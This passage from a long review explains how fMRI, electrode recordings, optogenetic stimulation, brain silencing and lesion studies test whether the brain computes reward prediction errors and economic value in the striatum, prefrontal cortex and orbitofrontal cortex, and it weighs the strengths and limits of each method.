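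### From blood oxygen to a fitted variable

Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, becomes weakly magnetic when it gives up its oxygen, which reduces the scanner's signal. When neurons in a region become more active, the local vessels deliver more fresh blood than the neurons need. The share of haemoglobin without oxygen falls, and the signal rises slightly, often by less than 1%. Neuroscientists call this the BOLD signal, for "blood oxygen level dependent". It peaks five or six seconds after a brief burst of activity and takes another ten seconds or so to settle.

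The scanner gives one number at a time for each voxel, a block of tissue typically about three millimetres across. A cortical voxel holds several hundred thousand neurons or more, and averaging over them can hide their responses to value. *The valuation system* (Bartra, McGuire and Kable, 2013) cites recordings in which about as many neurons decreased their firing as increased it when value rose. If a voxel contains equal numbers of both kinds, the changes may cancel out. A voxel's signal can also track value when none of its neurons does, for instance if some track the amount of a reward and others track its delay.

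To look for a prediction error, researchers choose a learning model, usually fit it to people's choices, and calculate the error on every trial. With a learning rate of 0.5 and rewards of 1, 1 and 0, the errors are 1, 0.5 and −0.75. The researchers place a pulse of that height at the moment of each outcome and smear the pulses out in the shape of the blood response. This gives a predicted curve, error(t), and for every voxel they fit

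signal(t) = b₀ + b₁ × outcome(t) + b₂ × error(t) + noise,

where outcome(t) is the same kind of curve with pulses of equal height. The coefficient b₂ shows whether the size of the error matters beyond the fact that an outcome appeared. *Acute stress blunts prediction error signals in the dorsal striatum* used this method and found that the BOLD signal scaled with the error in the dorsal striatum and in the nucleus accumbens, the main part of the ventral striatum.

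A brain scan contains tens of thousands of voxels, so some will produce false positives by chance. If researchers test 50,000 voxels and accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of error for each, they can expect about 50 false positives. They therefore use stricter thresholds or count only clusters of neighbouring voxels, and the methods vary between laboratories.

### Prediction errors in the striatum

In 2003 John O'Doherty, Peter Dayan and colleagues scanned people as they learned that pictures predicted a pleasant taste. They sometimes withheld a predicted taste or gave one without warning. In their temporal-difference model, the prediction error occurred at the taste early in learning and at the picture later. Activity in the ventral striatum and the OFC correlated with this shifting error. But the blood response to a picture overlaps with the response to a taste a few seconds later, so the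 scanner separates the two less cleanly than an electrode would.

Their next experiment, in 2004, tested an idea from reinforcement-learning theory. In an *actor-critic* model, a critic learns the value of situations, an actor learns which actions to take, and both learn from the same prediction error. People chose between two pictures, one of which brought fruit juice 60% of the time and the other 30%. In a second version, a computer chose and the person only indicated which picture it had picked. Activity in the ventral striatum followed the prediction error in both versions, while activity in the dorsal striatum followed it mainly when people made the choice themselves. This is the pattern expected if the ventral striatum acts as the critic and the dorsal striatum as the actor.

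Learning theory gave the prediction error two roles, and without them the researchers would have had less reason to run the second version of the experiment. But the regression has a weakness, which Caplin and Dean pointed out. A region that responds only to juice will also correlate with the prediction error.

In *Is Avoiding an Aversive Outcome Rewarding?*, people chose between options either to win money or to avoid losing it. On the winning trials, the prediction error correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and part of the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. On the avoidance trials, the insula, a fold of cortex beneath the side of the brain, followed an error of the opposite sign, which rises when a bad outcome arrives unexpectedly. The ventral striatum followed the error less strongly on these trials than on the winning ones. A signal that measured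 all surprises on one scale should respond to avoiding a loss as it does to a gain, so the weaker response is evidence against such a signal, unless people cared less about the losses.

### The three conditions, tested in the scanner

The axiomatic test does not require choosing a learning rule. *Testing the reward prediction error hypothesis with an axiomatic model* (Rutledge, Dean, Caplin and Glimcher, 2010) applied the three conditions described earlier to fMRI data. In his 2010 lecture slides, *Dopamine and Reward Prediction Error*, Caplin presented the approach as a common language that would let economists and neuroscientists mean the same thing by "utility".

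People won or lost $5 in lotteries that gave them a 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% chance of winning. They knew the odds, so the researchers did not have to estimate what anyone had learned to expect. Eight combinations of odds and outcome were possible, since nobody can lose when winning is certain or win when it is impossible. To meet the conditions in this design, activity must be higher after a win than after a loss at the same odds, must be lower after either outcome as the chance of winning rises, and must be the same after a certain win and a certain loss.

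Activity in the striatum, medial prefrontal cortex, amygdala and posterior cingulate cortex (on the inner face of the brain, towards the back) met the conditions. Activity in the anterior (front) insula failed them, which rules out every reward prediction error model of that activity. Further analysis suggested that the insula might instead carry a signal related to salience, which would fail the conditions for the same reason as the surprise signal in the earlier table.

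The passes are weaker evidence than the failure. The condition on certain outcomes requires the responses to them to be equal, and researchers accept that it holds when they find no reliable difference, which is easier when the data are noisy. The pass in the medial prefrontal cortex is also surprising, because many studies report value signals there, and a pure value signal should distinguish a certain win from a certain loss. But the test concerns the moment when the outcome appears, and the same region may signal value while a person is still deciding.

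In a companion paper, *Measuring beliefs and rewards*, the same team reported that the nucleus accumbens passed the tests and found evidence there of separate signals for positive and negative errors. This separation recalls the dopamine neurons that Bayer and Glimcher recorded, which carried little information about the size of negative errors.

The method also works for pain. *Representation of aversive prediction errors in the human periaqueductal gray* (Roy, Shohamy and colleagues, 2014) reports brain scans of people learning to avoid painful stimulation. The scans showed signals for errors in predicting pain in the periaqueductal gray, a small midbrain region that helps control pain. The analysis suggested that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, supported by part of the striatum, supplied the expected value needed to compute these errors.

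Electrode recordings from the nucleus accumbens provide weaker evidence of a reward prediction error than imaging does. Stenner, Rutledge and colleagues (2015), in *No unified reward prediction error in local field potentials*, recorded from six patients who had electrodes there to treat epilepsy. The patients accepted or rejected gambles with an even chance of winning or losing money. After the outcome, the electrical signals correlated with a prediction error in every patient, but a simple difference between winning and losing explained them better. The study was small, and these signals mostly reflect the summed inputs to many cells, so the result does not overturn the imaging findings. It is still a real example of a signal that passed the usual regression test for a prediction error without being one.

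### One person's discounting, compared with the brain's

Prediction errors concern learning. The imaging experiment closest to the economists' idea of value is by Kable and Glimcher, in *The neural correlates of subjective value during intertemporal choice*, which appeared in 2007. On each trial, people chose between $20 now and a larger sum later, from $20.25 to $110, after a delay of six hours to 180 days. People differ greatly in how much a delay bothers them, and an amount of A dollars after D days was worth

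SV = A / (1 + kD)

dollars now, where k is a number that the researchers estimated for each person from the choices. A larger k means more impatience. The middle row of the table uses a k close to the group's median, and the other two rows use those of the most patient and the most impulsive person.

| k | $40 in 30 days is worth | $40 in 180 days is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | $39.41 | $36.70 |
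| 0.0097 | $30.98 | $14.57 |
| 0.1189 | $8.76 | $1.79 |

For the person in the middle row, $40 in 30 days is worth 40 / (1 + 0.0097 × 30) = 40 / 1.291, or about $31 now. This person should choose $40 in a month over $20 now, but should take the $20 if the $40 is six months away. The patient person should wait for the $40 in both cases, and the impulsive person should take the $20 in both. The formula treats value as proportional to money. If it isn't, the curves still describe subjective value, but they mix the effect of the amount with the effect of the delay.

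Twelve people took part in preliminary sessions, and Kable and Glimcher scanned the ten whose discount rate, k, was stable. The immediate offer was always $20 and never appeared on the screen. They calculated the subjective value of each delayed offer from the person's own k and used it as the regressor. Activity in the ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex tracked this value 6 to 10 seconds into the trial. Subjective value explained the activity better than the amount, the delay or the person's choice did. It also did better than values calculated with one k for everybody, which is good evidence that the signal reflected individual preferences.

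They then estimated k from brain activity instead of from choices by finding the value that best fitted the formula to the activity. This gave a neural k for each region of each person. People with a higher behavioural k had a higher neural k, and the median difference between the two was close to zero.

This comparison was partly circular at first, as the researchers acknowledged, because they had picked the voxels for their fit to subjective value. They repeated it in voxels that responded to amount or to delay, which they chose without using k. The relationship held when they pooled the three regions (slope 0.70 on a logarithmic scale, standard error 0.31), but it was not significant in any region alone. The pooled points also came from the same few people, so they were not independent. The match between brain and behaviour is therefore less exact than the first analysis suggests.

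The experiment also provided evidence about a 2004 proposal by Samuel McClure and colleagues that these three regions form an impulsive system that values immediate rewards, while other areas value later ones more patiently. In Kable and Glimcher's data, activity in the three regions changed when only the delayed offer changed, so they cannot value only immediate rewards. It is less clear whether they mainly value immediate rewards. An impulsive system should discount delayed rewards more steeply than the person does. The regions did not, but the data could statistically reject steeper discounting only in voxels chosen for their fit to subjective value.

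Kable and Glimcher concluded that the brain explicitly represents subjective value, and that preference functions are more than an "as if" description. Their design does not show which value the brain represents, because with one option fixed, the sum of the two options' values, their difference, their ratio and the value of the chosen option all give similar patterns. However, *Comparing Discounting of Potentially Real Rewards and Losses* reports no region that followed the difference in value between immediate and delayed options. It was a weak test, because many of its participants hardly varied their choices.

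### One scale for unlike goods

If the brain has a common currency, the same region should track the value of money, snacks and other goods. According to the review *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, Chib and colleagues found such a region in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Its activity rose with the amount people were willing to pay for gambles for money, trinkets and snacks.

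Bartra and colleagues combined 206 fMRI studies with 3,857 participants. For each study, they marked every point within 10 millimetres of a reported peak of activity, then looked for places where the marked areas overlapped across studies more often than they would if the peaks had fallen at random. Of the 200 studies that reported more activity for more valuable things, 42% had a peak near the same spot in the left striatum, and 23.5% had one near the same spot in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

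The researchers then looked for voxels that met five criteria. More studies had to report activity rising with value than falling with it, and the rise had to appear during decisions, on receiving the outcome, for money, and for primary rewards such as drinks, smells and attractive faces. Two clusters met all five, one in the ventral striatum and one in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. In 2014 John Clithero and Antonio Rangel reached a similar conclusion in a separate meta-analysis and added the posterior cingulate cortex. They also reported a gradient within the prefrontal region, with concrete rewards towards the back and abstract ones towards the front.

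Different rewards can activate the same brain area without being represented on a shared scale. The two clusters measured 4.0 and 3.6 cubic centimetres, and the sphere that Bartra and colleagues drew around a single peak measured 4.1. One group of neurons could respond to money and another to juice within a volume of that size. Even if the same neurons responded to both, a common currency would also require that $2 and a drink worth $2 to the person evoke equal activity, which a map of peaks cannot show.

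Studies that measure value the same way give some support. *Economic value in the Brain* (Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies using auctions in which people state the most they would pay and do best to state it truthfully. A conference abstract of the same analysis reports that, across 24 studies with 731 participants, willingness to pay correlated with activity in the ventral striatum on both sides of the brain and in several prefrontal areas.

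*The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation* shows how a pooled result can mislead. People valued four categories of goods, including proposals to protect the environment. Across all four categories, activity in the ventral striatum, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the posterior parietal cortex followed people's preferences. But when the researchers analysed the environmental proposals separately, the values people stated for them did not correlate with activity in the usual value regions. Either the common scale does not extend to such goods, or asking people what they would pay does not measure how much they value them.

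The value regions also overlap with the *default mode network*, a set of areas that are more active at rest than during demanding tasks. Acikalin, Gorgolewski and Poldrack (2017), in *A Coordinate-Based Meta-Analysis of Overlaps in Regional Specialization and Functional Connectivity*, found considerable overlap in the ventromedial prefrontal and posterior cingulate cortex across 466 experiments. Choices are often easy when one option has very high value, so a region that is less active during difficult tasks could appear to track value. Kable and Glimcher tested two measures of difficulty and found no effect in their three regions, but not every study checks for this.

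### Value, salience and attention

In his review *The problem with value* (2014), O'Doherty argued that many reported value signals might reflect something else, because a reward that a person wants also draws their attention, changes their heart rate, leads them to prepare a movement and carries information. He added that a brain region might represent an outcome's identity, such as its taste, rather than its value.

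Losses help to separate value from salience, because a value signal should fall as losses grow while a salience signal should rise. Both should rise with larger gains. In Bartra and colleagues' data, the anterior insula fitted salience, which agrees with its failure in the axiomatic test. The striatum showed both patterns, with the front and lower part looking more like value. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex also looked like value, but there was little evidence on losses. Only 10 of the 206 studies reported places where activity was greater for a smaller penalty than for a larger one, and those places did not cluster reliably anywhere in the brain.

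In smaller experiments, too, the striatum responded to both value and salience. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* separated the two in 18 people. Value affected both the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, while salience had a significant effect only in the ventral striatum. Cooper and Knutson (2007), in *Valence and salience contribute to nucleus accumbens activation*, found that activity rose for gains and fell for losses when the outcome was certain, but rose for both when it was uncertain. In *Bayesian deconvolution for computational cognitive modeling of fMRI data*, the prospect of losing $5 also evoked more striatal activity than having nothing at stake. An experiment that offers only rewards therefore cannot distinguish a striatal value signal from a response to anything important.

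### Gains, losses and seventy teams

Most people refuse a coin toss that pays $10 for heads and costs $10 for tails. Psychologists call this tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains *loss aversion*. One explanation is that losses trigger a separate fear response, perhaps in the amygdala or the insula. Another is that the brain has a single value signal that falls more steeply for losses than it rises for gains.

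In 2007 Sabrina Tom, Craig Fox, Christopher Trepel and Russell Poldrack scanned 16 people as they accepted or rejected coin tosses with gains of $10 to $40 and losses of $5 to $20. The median person weighted losses 1.93 times as heavily as gains, and so needed a possible gain of about $19 to risk losing $10. Activity in the striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rose with the possible gain and fell with the possible loss. No region became more active as losses grew. In the ventral striatum, people who were more loss averse showed a steeper fall relative to the rise. These results favour a single signal for both gains and losses. However, Canessa and Motterlini (2013) point out in *The Functional and Structural Neural Basis of Individual Differences in Loss Aversion* that this account conflicts with evidence that damage to the amygdala eliminates loss aversion.

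In a 2020 *Nature* paper, Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues used a similar task to study how much results vary when different teams analyse the same data. They scanned 108 people and gave the data to 70 research teams to test nine hypotheses. No two teams analysed the data in the same way. About 84% of the teams reported a significant fall in ventromedial prefrontal cortex activity as possible losses grew, in the half of the participants who saw gains up to twice the size of the losses. Only about 6% reported a significant effect for each of the three hypotheses about the amygdala. For each of the other five, between 21% and 37% did. Four of these five were that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex or the ventral striatum rises with possible gains, as expected of a value signal.

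Much of the disagreement among the teams came from decisions late in the analysis, such as where to set the threshold and how to define a region's boundary. Many teams that reached opposite conclusions had similar maps of activity before they applied a threshold, and combining all the teams' maps revealed significant agreement about which regions were active. The study therefore weakens the case for a value signal less than the opposite conclusions suggest, but it is a reason to rely less on any single published "yes" or "no". It also affects meta-analyses that count reported peaks, because each peak depends on one laboratory's choices of this kind.

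## Lesions, inactivation and stimulation

Brain scans and electrode recordings can show that neural activity varies with value, but not that the animal uses that activity to choose. In Bhandari's *New insight into how brain neurons influence choices* (2020), Padoa-Schioppa explains that value signals can also guide learning, emotion, attention and some aspects of movement. Some value signals, such as chosen value, arrive too late to affect the choice.

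Activity is *necessary* for a kind of choice if the animal can't choose normally without it. Researchers test this by damaging the region or temporarily silencing it. Activity is *sufficient* for an effect if producing it artificially causes the effect while everything else stays the same. Researchers test this by stimulating the region.

Silencing and stimulation can both give misleading results. Silencing a region may impair an animal's choices because the animal can no longer see the offers or make the right movement, so a good experiment includes a similar task without the choice. If silencing changes nothing, the method may have failed, so researchers also need a task that the same silencing does disrupt. Even if the silencing worked, the region may normally contribute to choices that other regions can handle without it. Stimulation can drive neurons in ways that never occur naturally,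 and steering a language model raises the same concern.

Most of the experiments below used *optogenetics*, in which researchers give chosen neurons the gene for a light-sensitive protein, often by injecting a virus, and shine light on them through an optical fibre. Depending on the protein, the light makes the neurons fire or stops them from firing. Light can affect neurons for a fraction of a second, whereas drugs act for minutes or hours. According to *The Dopamine Prediction Error*, the evidence that brief dopamine signals match a prediction error was largely, if not entirely, correlational before optogenetics.

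### Dopamine at the moment when learning should stop

Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, used the blocking design described earlier. Rats learned that a sound meant they could get sucrose by going to a port. The researchers then played the sound together with a light and kept giving the sucrose. Since the sound already predicted the sucrose, the rats should have learned little about the light. In one group, the researchers stimulated dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area for one second each time the sucrose arrived.

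If the stimulation acts as an error, the Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts that the light will gain value even though the sucrose doesn't change. Suppose the sucrose is worth 1, the sound already predicts 1 and the light predicts nothing. The natural error is then 0, as in the earlier blocking example. If the stimulation adds an artificial error of 0.5, both cues gain value until their predictions add up to 1.5, when the natural error of −0.5 cancels the artificial one. If the two cues gain equally, the light ends up with a value of 0.25.

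Two control groups had the same training. One consisted of littermates without the light-sensitive protein, and the other received the stimulation between trials. The statistics imply 28 rats across the three groups. When the light came on alone, the rats that had received stimulation with their sucrose spent more time in the port on the first trial than either control group. Averaged over three trials, the difference was only a trend (p = 0.055). The effect is modest, but the timing control is convincing because equally strong stimulation at the wrong moment did not produce the learning.

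The stimulation might instead have made the sucrose more valuable, which would produce a natural prediction error. To test this, Steinberg and colleagues gave rats two equally liked sucrose solutions with different flavours, and stimulated the neurons while the rats drank one. The rats' preferences did not change.

In a further experiment, rats learned that a sound predicted sucrose, and the researchers then replaced the sucrose with water. Control rats soon lost interest. Rats that received stimulation along with the water kept responding much longer. The next day, without stimulation, they still reached the port faster than the controls.

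These experiments show that dopamine activity can be sufficient for learning. In 2016 Chang and colleagues reported a counterpart for negative errors, in which briefly inhibiting dopamine neurons in rats restored the learning that a disappointing outcome would produce. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes a similar result from stimulating dopamine neurons in monkeys. The monkeys saw one picture followed by juice and another followed by the same juice plus stimulation. Over 20 to 25 repetitions they came to prefer the second picture, and their dopamine neurons responded more strongly to it.

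The timing of a signal also matters. *Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value* reports that dopamine neurons in mice tracked predicted value before an outcome and prediction error after it. The researchers manipulated the neurons with light at each time and found that learning depended on the error signal but not on the earlier one. The earlier signal therefore correlates with value, but this kind of learning does not need it.

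### What the dopamine signal teaches

A rat that responds to a light may have learned that the light is valuable, or that sucrose follows it. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* describes three experiments that activated rats' dopamine neurons during learning, with and without reward. A "model-free" error only adds cached value to whatever came before it. In all three experiments, the rats associated cues with the events that followed, whether these were rewards or neutral cues, but the cues did not acquire value. So dopamine can cause learning without attaching value to a cue, which agrees with the responses to neutral cues described earlier.

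Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, propose instead that the brief dopamine signal sets how much an animal learns from a trial, while a separate error determines the direction of the change. In their account, the mouse improves its policy directly and doesn't have to learn the value of the cue.

Thirsty mice heard a tone and got sweetened water a second after it ended, whatever they did. Over several hundred trials, the mice learned to lick in preparation and so collected the water faster. If the dopamine response were the error that drives learning, mice with larger responses at the start should have learned more. But among nine mice, those with larger responses in the first 100 trials later prepared less (r = −0.85) and took longer to collect the water.

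Coddington and colleagues then paired a flash of light with stimulation of dopamine neurons, which was weaker in one group of mice and stronger in another. The weaker stimulation evoked about 1.4 times the dopamine response to an unexpected reward, and the stronger evoked about 5.5 times that response. After five days, the flash evoked a dopamine response in the seven mice given the stronger stimulation but not in the ten given the weaker. Natural bursts after a reward last 0.2 seconds or less. Steinberg and colleagues stimulated for a full second and did not match the strength to a natural reward, so their rats may also have received an unnaturally large signal.

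In the most informative experiment, Coddington and colleagues used stimulation to roughly double the natural dopamine response to the water on certain trials. Five mice received the stimulation when they had licked just before the water came, and six received it when they had not. If dopamine reinforces whatever the animal has just done, the first group should have licked more than the second. Instead, they licked less, and their dopamine response to the tone was also smaller.

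An example with invented numbers illustrates why a learning rate could have this effect. After each trial, the mouse's tendency to lick changes by the rate multiplied by the error. Coddington and colleagues argue that a mouse that has licked in advance is already performing well, so the outcome is more often slightly worse than expected. Suppose trials with and without early licking are equally common, with average errors of −0.2 and +0.2, and the rate is 0.1. The changes, −0.02 and +0.02, cancel. If dopamine doubles the rate on the licking trials, the changes become −0.04 and +0.02, and the mouse licks less over time. If dopamine instead added 0.2 to the error on those trials, the changes would be 0 and +0.02, and the mouse would lick more.

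When the researchers gave four new mice much larger stimulation on the licking trials, the mice did lick more. They concluded that an unnaturally strong signal can act like an error as well as raise the learning rate. This would reconcile their account with the unblocking result, but the groups were small, the errors were inferred from how quickly the mice collected the water, and the researchers did not test blocking. Both laboratories' results show that dopamine affects learning. It is still unsettled whether a burst of natural size affects what the animal learns or only how much.

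### Stimulating the OFC of monkeys

Because offer value cells adapt to the range of values on offer, stimulating them should bias choices towards the juice with the larger range. Suppose that offers of juice A range in value from 0 to 6, offers of juice B range from 0 to 12, and the firing rate of each juice's cells rises by 12 spikes per second across its range. One extra spike per second then stands for a value of 0.5 in the A cells and 1 in the B cells. A current that adds two spikes per second to every cell would raise the value signalled for each offer of A by 1 and for each offer of B by 2, so the monkey should choose B more often.

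In experiments published in 2020, Ballesta and colleagues tested this by passing a 50-microampere current into the OFC while two monkeys looked at pairs of offers. Over 96 sessions, the monkeys' choices shifted towards the juice with the wider range of values. The correlation was at least 0.34, so the ranges explained a modest part of the variation between sessions. They also ran 33 pairs of back-to-back sessions with the same juices and the electrode in the same place, changing only the amounts on offer. The bias again followed the ranges, so the electrode's position probably did not cause it.

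A monkey confused by the current might fall back on the juice it usually takes. To check this, the researchers looked only at 31 sessions in which the monkeys had split their choices almost equally, and found a correlation of at least 0.45. This is the best evidence that the OFC's value signals can affect choice, because the researchers could derive the direction of the bias from the recordings.

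In the other 2020 experiment, the two offers appeared one after the other. Strong current during one offer made the monkey more likely to pick the other one. A current of 125 microamperes during the second offer also made choices noisier. But that much current can affect nearby nerve fibres, so the disruption might have occurred in another region.

For that reason, Ballesta and colleagues used only 5 to 15 microamperes in their 2022 experiment, in which monkeys chose between two juices offered one after the other. They argued that choices can become noisier because of noise in the values, noise in the comparison, or errors in movement. The monkey must work out a value during each offer but can compare the two only when the second appears. In 49 sessions with current during the first offer, choices were as consistent as usual. In 42 sessions with current during the second offer, choices became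 less consistent, but the relative value of the juices stayed the same. Error rates and response times didn't change either, which is evidence against a loss of motivation.

They concluded that the OFC helps to compare values as well as to represent them. Because they argued by elimination, this conclusion depends on the first-offer result being a fair control. Noise in the value of the second offer might affect the choice more than noise in the value of the first, which would produce the same pattern without any comparison in the OFC.

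### Silencing the OFC of mice and rats

Stimulation does not show that an animal needs its OFC to choose. Kuwabara and colleagues tested whether mice need it to choose between water and sugar water. The smell indicated which liquid was on offer, and its strength indicated the amount. The researchers silenced the lateral orbital area by using light to excite its inhibitory neurons, which suppress the cells around them. In five of the seven mice, the light-sensitive protein was restricted to that area, so the effect was unlikely to come from neighbouring regions.

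When the area was silenced, the relative value of the liquids rose in some sessions and fell in others, and choices became noisier in all seven mice. The mice tended to fall back on simple habits, such as licking on the same side or repeating their last choice. Three mice without the protein received the same light and chose normally.

*Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* reports experiments in which rats chose between blackcurrant and lemon water. Silencing the ventrolateral OFC in 12 rats made their choices less consistent and disrupted their flavour preferences. Silencing the dorsomedial striatum, the upper inner part of the striatum, also made choices less consistent but left flavour preferences intact. Silencing only the nerve fibres that run from the OFC to the dorsomedial striatum had the same effects as silencing the dorsomedial striatum itself.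 Silencing two other candidate regions had no detectable effect.

The researchers then removed the choice and offered one reward at a time. Rats normally respond faster to a cue for a larger reward, and they still did so with the OFC or striatum silenced. They could therefore see the cues, move normally and tell which cue meant more. The OFC also signalled the chosen side slightly earlier than the striatum when rats took the larger reward, but this lead disappeared when they took the smaller one. This is consistent with the OFC passing a choice on to the striatum.

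In 2017 Gardner and colleagues reported that silencing the lateral OFC did not change rats' economic choices. The rats chose between different numbers of food pellets in flavours such as banana and bacon, and switched flavours at ratios from 1:1 to more than 8:1. Their preferences were stable and transitive, so these were economic choices by the usual standards. The same silencing method did disrupt how the rats responded to cues for food that had lost its value.

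In 2018 they silenced the medial OFC of six rats while the animals looked at the offers. If that region supplied the values of the flavours and another supplied the amounts, silencing it should have shifted the rats towards choosing whichever side had more pellets, with an indifference point of 1:1. Over 50 pairs of sessions, the average indifference point was about 1.65 whether the laser was on or off. In the 31 pairs with stronger preferences, it was 2.04 with the laser on and 2.03 with it off. The test could have detected a change of about a tenth, and silencing did not make choices noisier. Silencing did disrupt the other task described earlier, so the method was working.

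| Experiment | Animals | What the researchers silenced | Relative value of the goods | Consistency of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwabara and colleagues | 7 mice | Lateral orbital area | Shifted erratically | Fell |
| *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum* | 12 rats | Ventrolateral OFC | Shifted | Fell |
| Same | 6 rats | Dorsomedial striatum | Unchanged | Fell |
| Same | 7 rats | Fibres from the OFC to the dorsomedial striatum | Unchanged | Fell |
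| Same | 7 rats | Prelimbic cortex | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Same | 6 rats | Mediodorsal thalamus | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Gardner and colleagues | 6 rats | Medial OFC | Unchanged | Unchanged |

### Patients with frontal damage

Evidence that people need these regions comes from patients with brain damage. In 2011 Camille and colleagues tested whether people with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe obey the generalized axiom of revealed preference, a condition on how people spend a budget. Suppose a shopper spends $10 on basket P when basket Q costs $8. The choice reveals a preference for P. If the shopper later buys Q when it costs $10 and P costs $8, the two choices contradict each other. *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior* reports that patients with medial prefrontal damage violate this axiom, and transitivity, more often than people without damage.

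A patient's choices may contradict each other because the patient has no consistent values, or because the patient has consistent values that vary from one moment to the next. Counting contradictions doesn't distinguish these cases. A person who picks A over B, B over C and A over C 90% of the time each will produce a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, in about 9% of rounds in which each choice is made once. If the preferences are weaker, at 60% each, cycles occur in 24% of rounds, although the underlying ranking is the same.

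Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, therefore repeated each choice 15 times. They assumed that a person has some ranking of the options at each moment, and that the ranking may change from one choice to the next. Each ranking is transitive, so whatever the mixture of rankings, the choice frequencies must satisfy

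P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

With 60% for each pair, the left side is 0.6, which is allowed. A person whose preferences are truly circular might pick A over B and B over C 90% of the time each, but A over C only 10% of the time. The left side is then 1.7, which no mixture of rankings can produce.

Yu and colleagues tested 13 patients with ventromedial damage, 10 with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe and 20 healthy people, using artworks, chocolate bars and gambles. The ventromedial patients' choices met the condition in all 39 tests, while the healthy people's choices broke it in 5 of 60. Random choices would also meet it, since 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, but the patients had clear preferences between many pairs. A separate model of their choices and response times indicated that their decisions were noisier than those of either comparison group.

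In a second set of choices that people made only once, the ventromedial patients produced cycles 9.9% of the time, compared with 5.7% for healthy people and 9.1% for the other frontal patients. The higher rate therefore wasn't specific to ventromedial damage. Such damage seems to make preferences less stable without abolishing them, which could also explain the earlier patients' contradictions.

*Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023) reviewed the wider literature on such patients and found that their inconsistencies, when they appear, are small. The patients still make decisions readily. In a gambling task, they rated winning money as just as pleasant as other people did, although brain scans show that activity in the region tracks such pleasure. Deficits appear more consistently when the value of something changes, for instance when patients have eaten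 enough of a food or when a winning option starts to lose.

Damage can make some decisions better. Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making*, studied 17 people with damage on one side of the medial prefrontal cortex and one with damage on both sides. They learned which option was more likely to win and bet money on it. Healthy people's bets depended partly on their previous bet, and this kind of bias was weaker in the people with damage.

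In *Human ventromedial prefrontal lesions alter incentivisation by reward*, Manohar and Husain (2016) measured how much faster 19 patients moved their eyes when more money was at stake. Reward had less effect on the patients as a group than on healthy people, but some responded unusually strongly. Such differences between patients are hard to interpret because natural damage rarely follows the boundaries of a region, and the brain has had time to reorganize before researchers test the patient.

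### Explanations for the conflict

A difference between species is unlikely to explain why monkeys and mice appeared to need the OFC while rats in some experiments did not, because silencing the OFC impaired rats' choices in the blackcurrant and lemon experiment.

The effect of disrupting the OFC depends on the exact location. *Specialized areas for value updating and goal selection* describes experiments in which researchers silenced two parts of the OFC, about 5 millimetres apart, in five monkeys before or after the animals had eaten their fill of one food. The effect on choices varied markedly with the area and the timing. Panayi and Killcross (2018), in *Functional heterogeneity within the rodent lateral orbitofrontal cortex*, found that lateral OFC damage kept rats from adjusting to a devalued food when a cue predicted it, but not when their own action produced it. Experiments that silence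 "the OFC" may therefore affect different functions.

The methods also differ in strength. Gardner and colleagues used a protein that inhibits neurons directly, while Kuwabara and colleagues excited inhibitory cells because this often silences an area more completely. Incomplete silencing might leave enough activity for an easy choice but still disrupt a harder task.

Training could matter too. Gardner and colleagues retrained their rats for about five weeks after surgery, and the animals met the same flavours repeatedly. Established choices might not require the OFC, whereas choices with new or changed values would. The satiety experiments fit this idea. *Prefrontal cortex interactions with the amygdala in primates* reviews evidence that monkeys rely on the OFC and the amygdala together to update the value of a food and link it to the objects that predict it. But practice alone cannot explain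 the difference, because silencing also affected Kuwabara's mice and the rats in the flavoured-water experiment, which were well trained too.

Gardner and colleagues favour the explanation that several overlapping circuits can each support economic choice. If so, when either the lateral or the medial OFC is silenced, the other can still support choice, along with regions outside the OFC. This would also explain how well patients cope. It does not easily explain the flavoured-water experiment, in which silencing either the OFC or part of the striatum was enough to impair choice, as one would expect if the two regions worked in series. The circuits may be redundant in some tasks and not in others, but that idea is difficult to refute unless researchers can predict in which tasks they are redundant.

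None of these experiments tested the same rats on both choice tasks using the same silencing method. An experiment that did would separate the effects of the task from those of the method. Silencing the medial and lateral OFC together would test whether each can compensate for the loss of the other.

### Where the brain computes value

The monkey experiments support the claim that value signals in the OFC influence choice, but they do not show that the OFC calculates those values. It might receive them from another region and pass them on, in which case stimulating it would bias choices in the same way.

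The rats in the flavoured-water experiment still responded faster to cues for larger rewards when their OFC was silenced, so some other part of the brain must have kept track of what the cues were worth. But they could no longer weigh the two options normally. In the patients, too, values seem to have survived but become less stable. These results are hard to reconcile with a single brain area that computes and stores value for every purpose.

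The evidence better fits a narrower role, in which the OFC updates values when circumstances change and helps apply them to a choice between goods. Even this may not hold for every choice, since the six rats kept choosing between pellets as before.

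## Re-analyses and simulations that question the value signals

Researchers who stimulated or silenced value signals relied on earlier recordings to locate them. If a recording only appeared to show value, there may be no value signal to manipulate. Critics have pressed this point hardest about the striatum, where researchers used reinforcement-learning theory to determine exactly which quantities to look for.

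### Action values in the striatum

An *action value* is the reward that an agent expects from taking a particular action. In Q-learning, a common reinforcement-learning method, the agent stores one such number, Q, for each action. After each trial it updates the number for the action it took,

Q(new) = Q(old) + α(reward − Q(old)),

and leaves the others alone. It then usually picks the action with the highest Q. If the brain works this way, some neurons should carry the value of turning left even when the animal is about to turn right.

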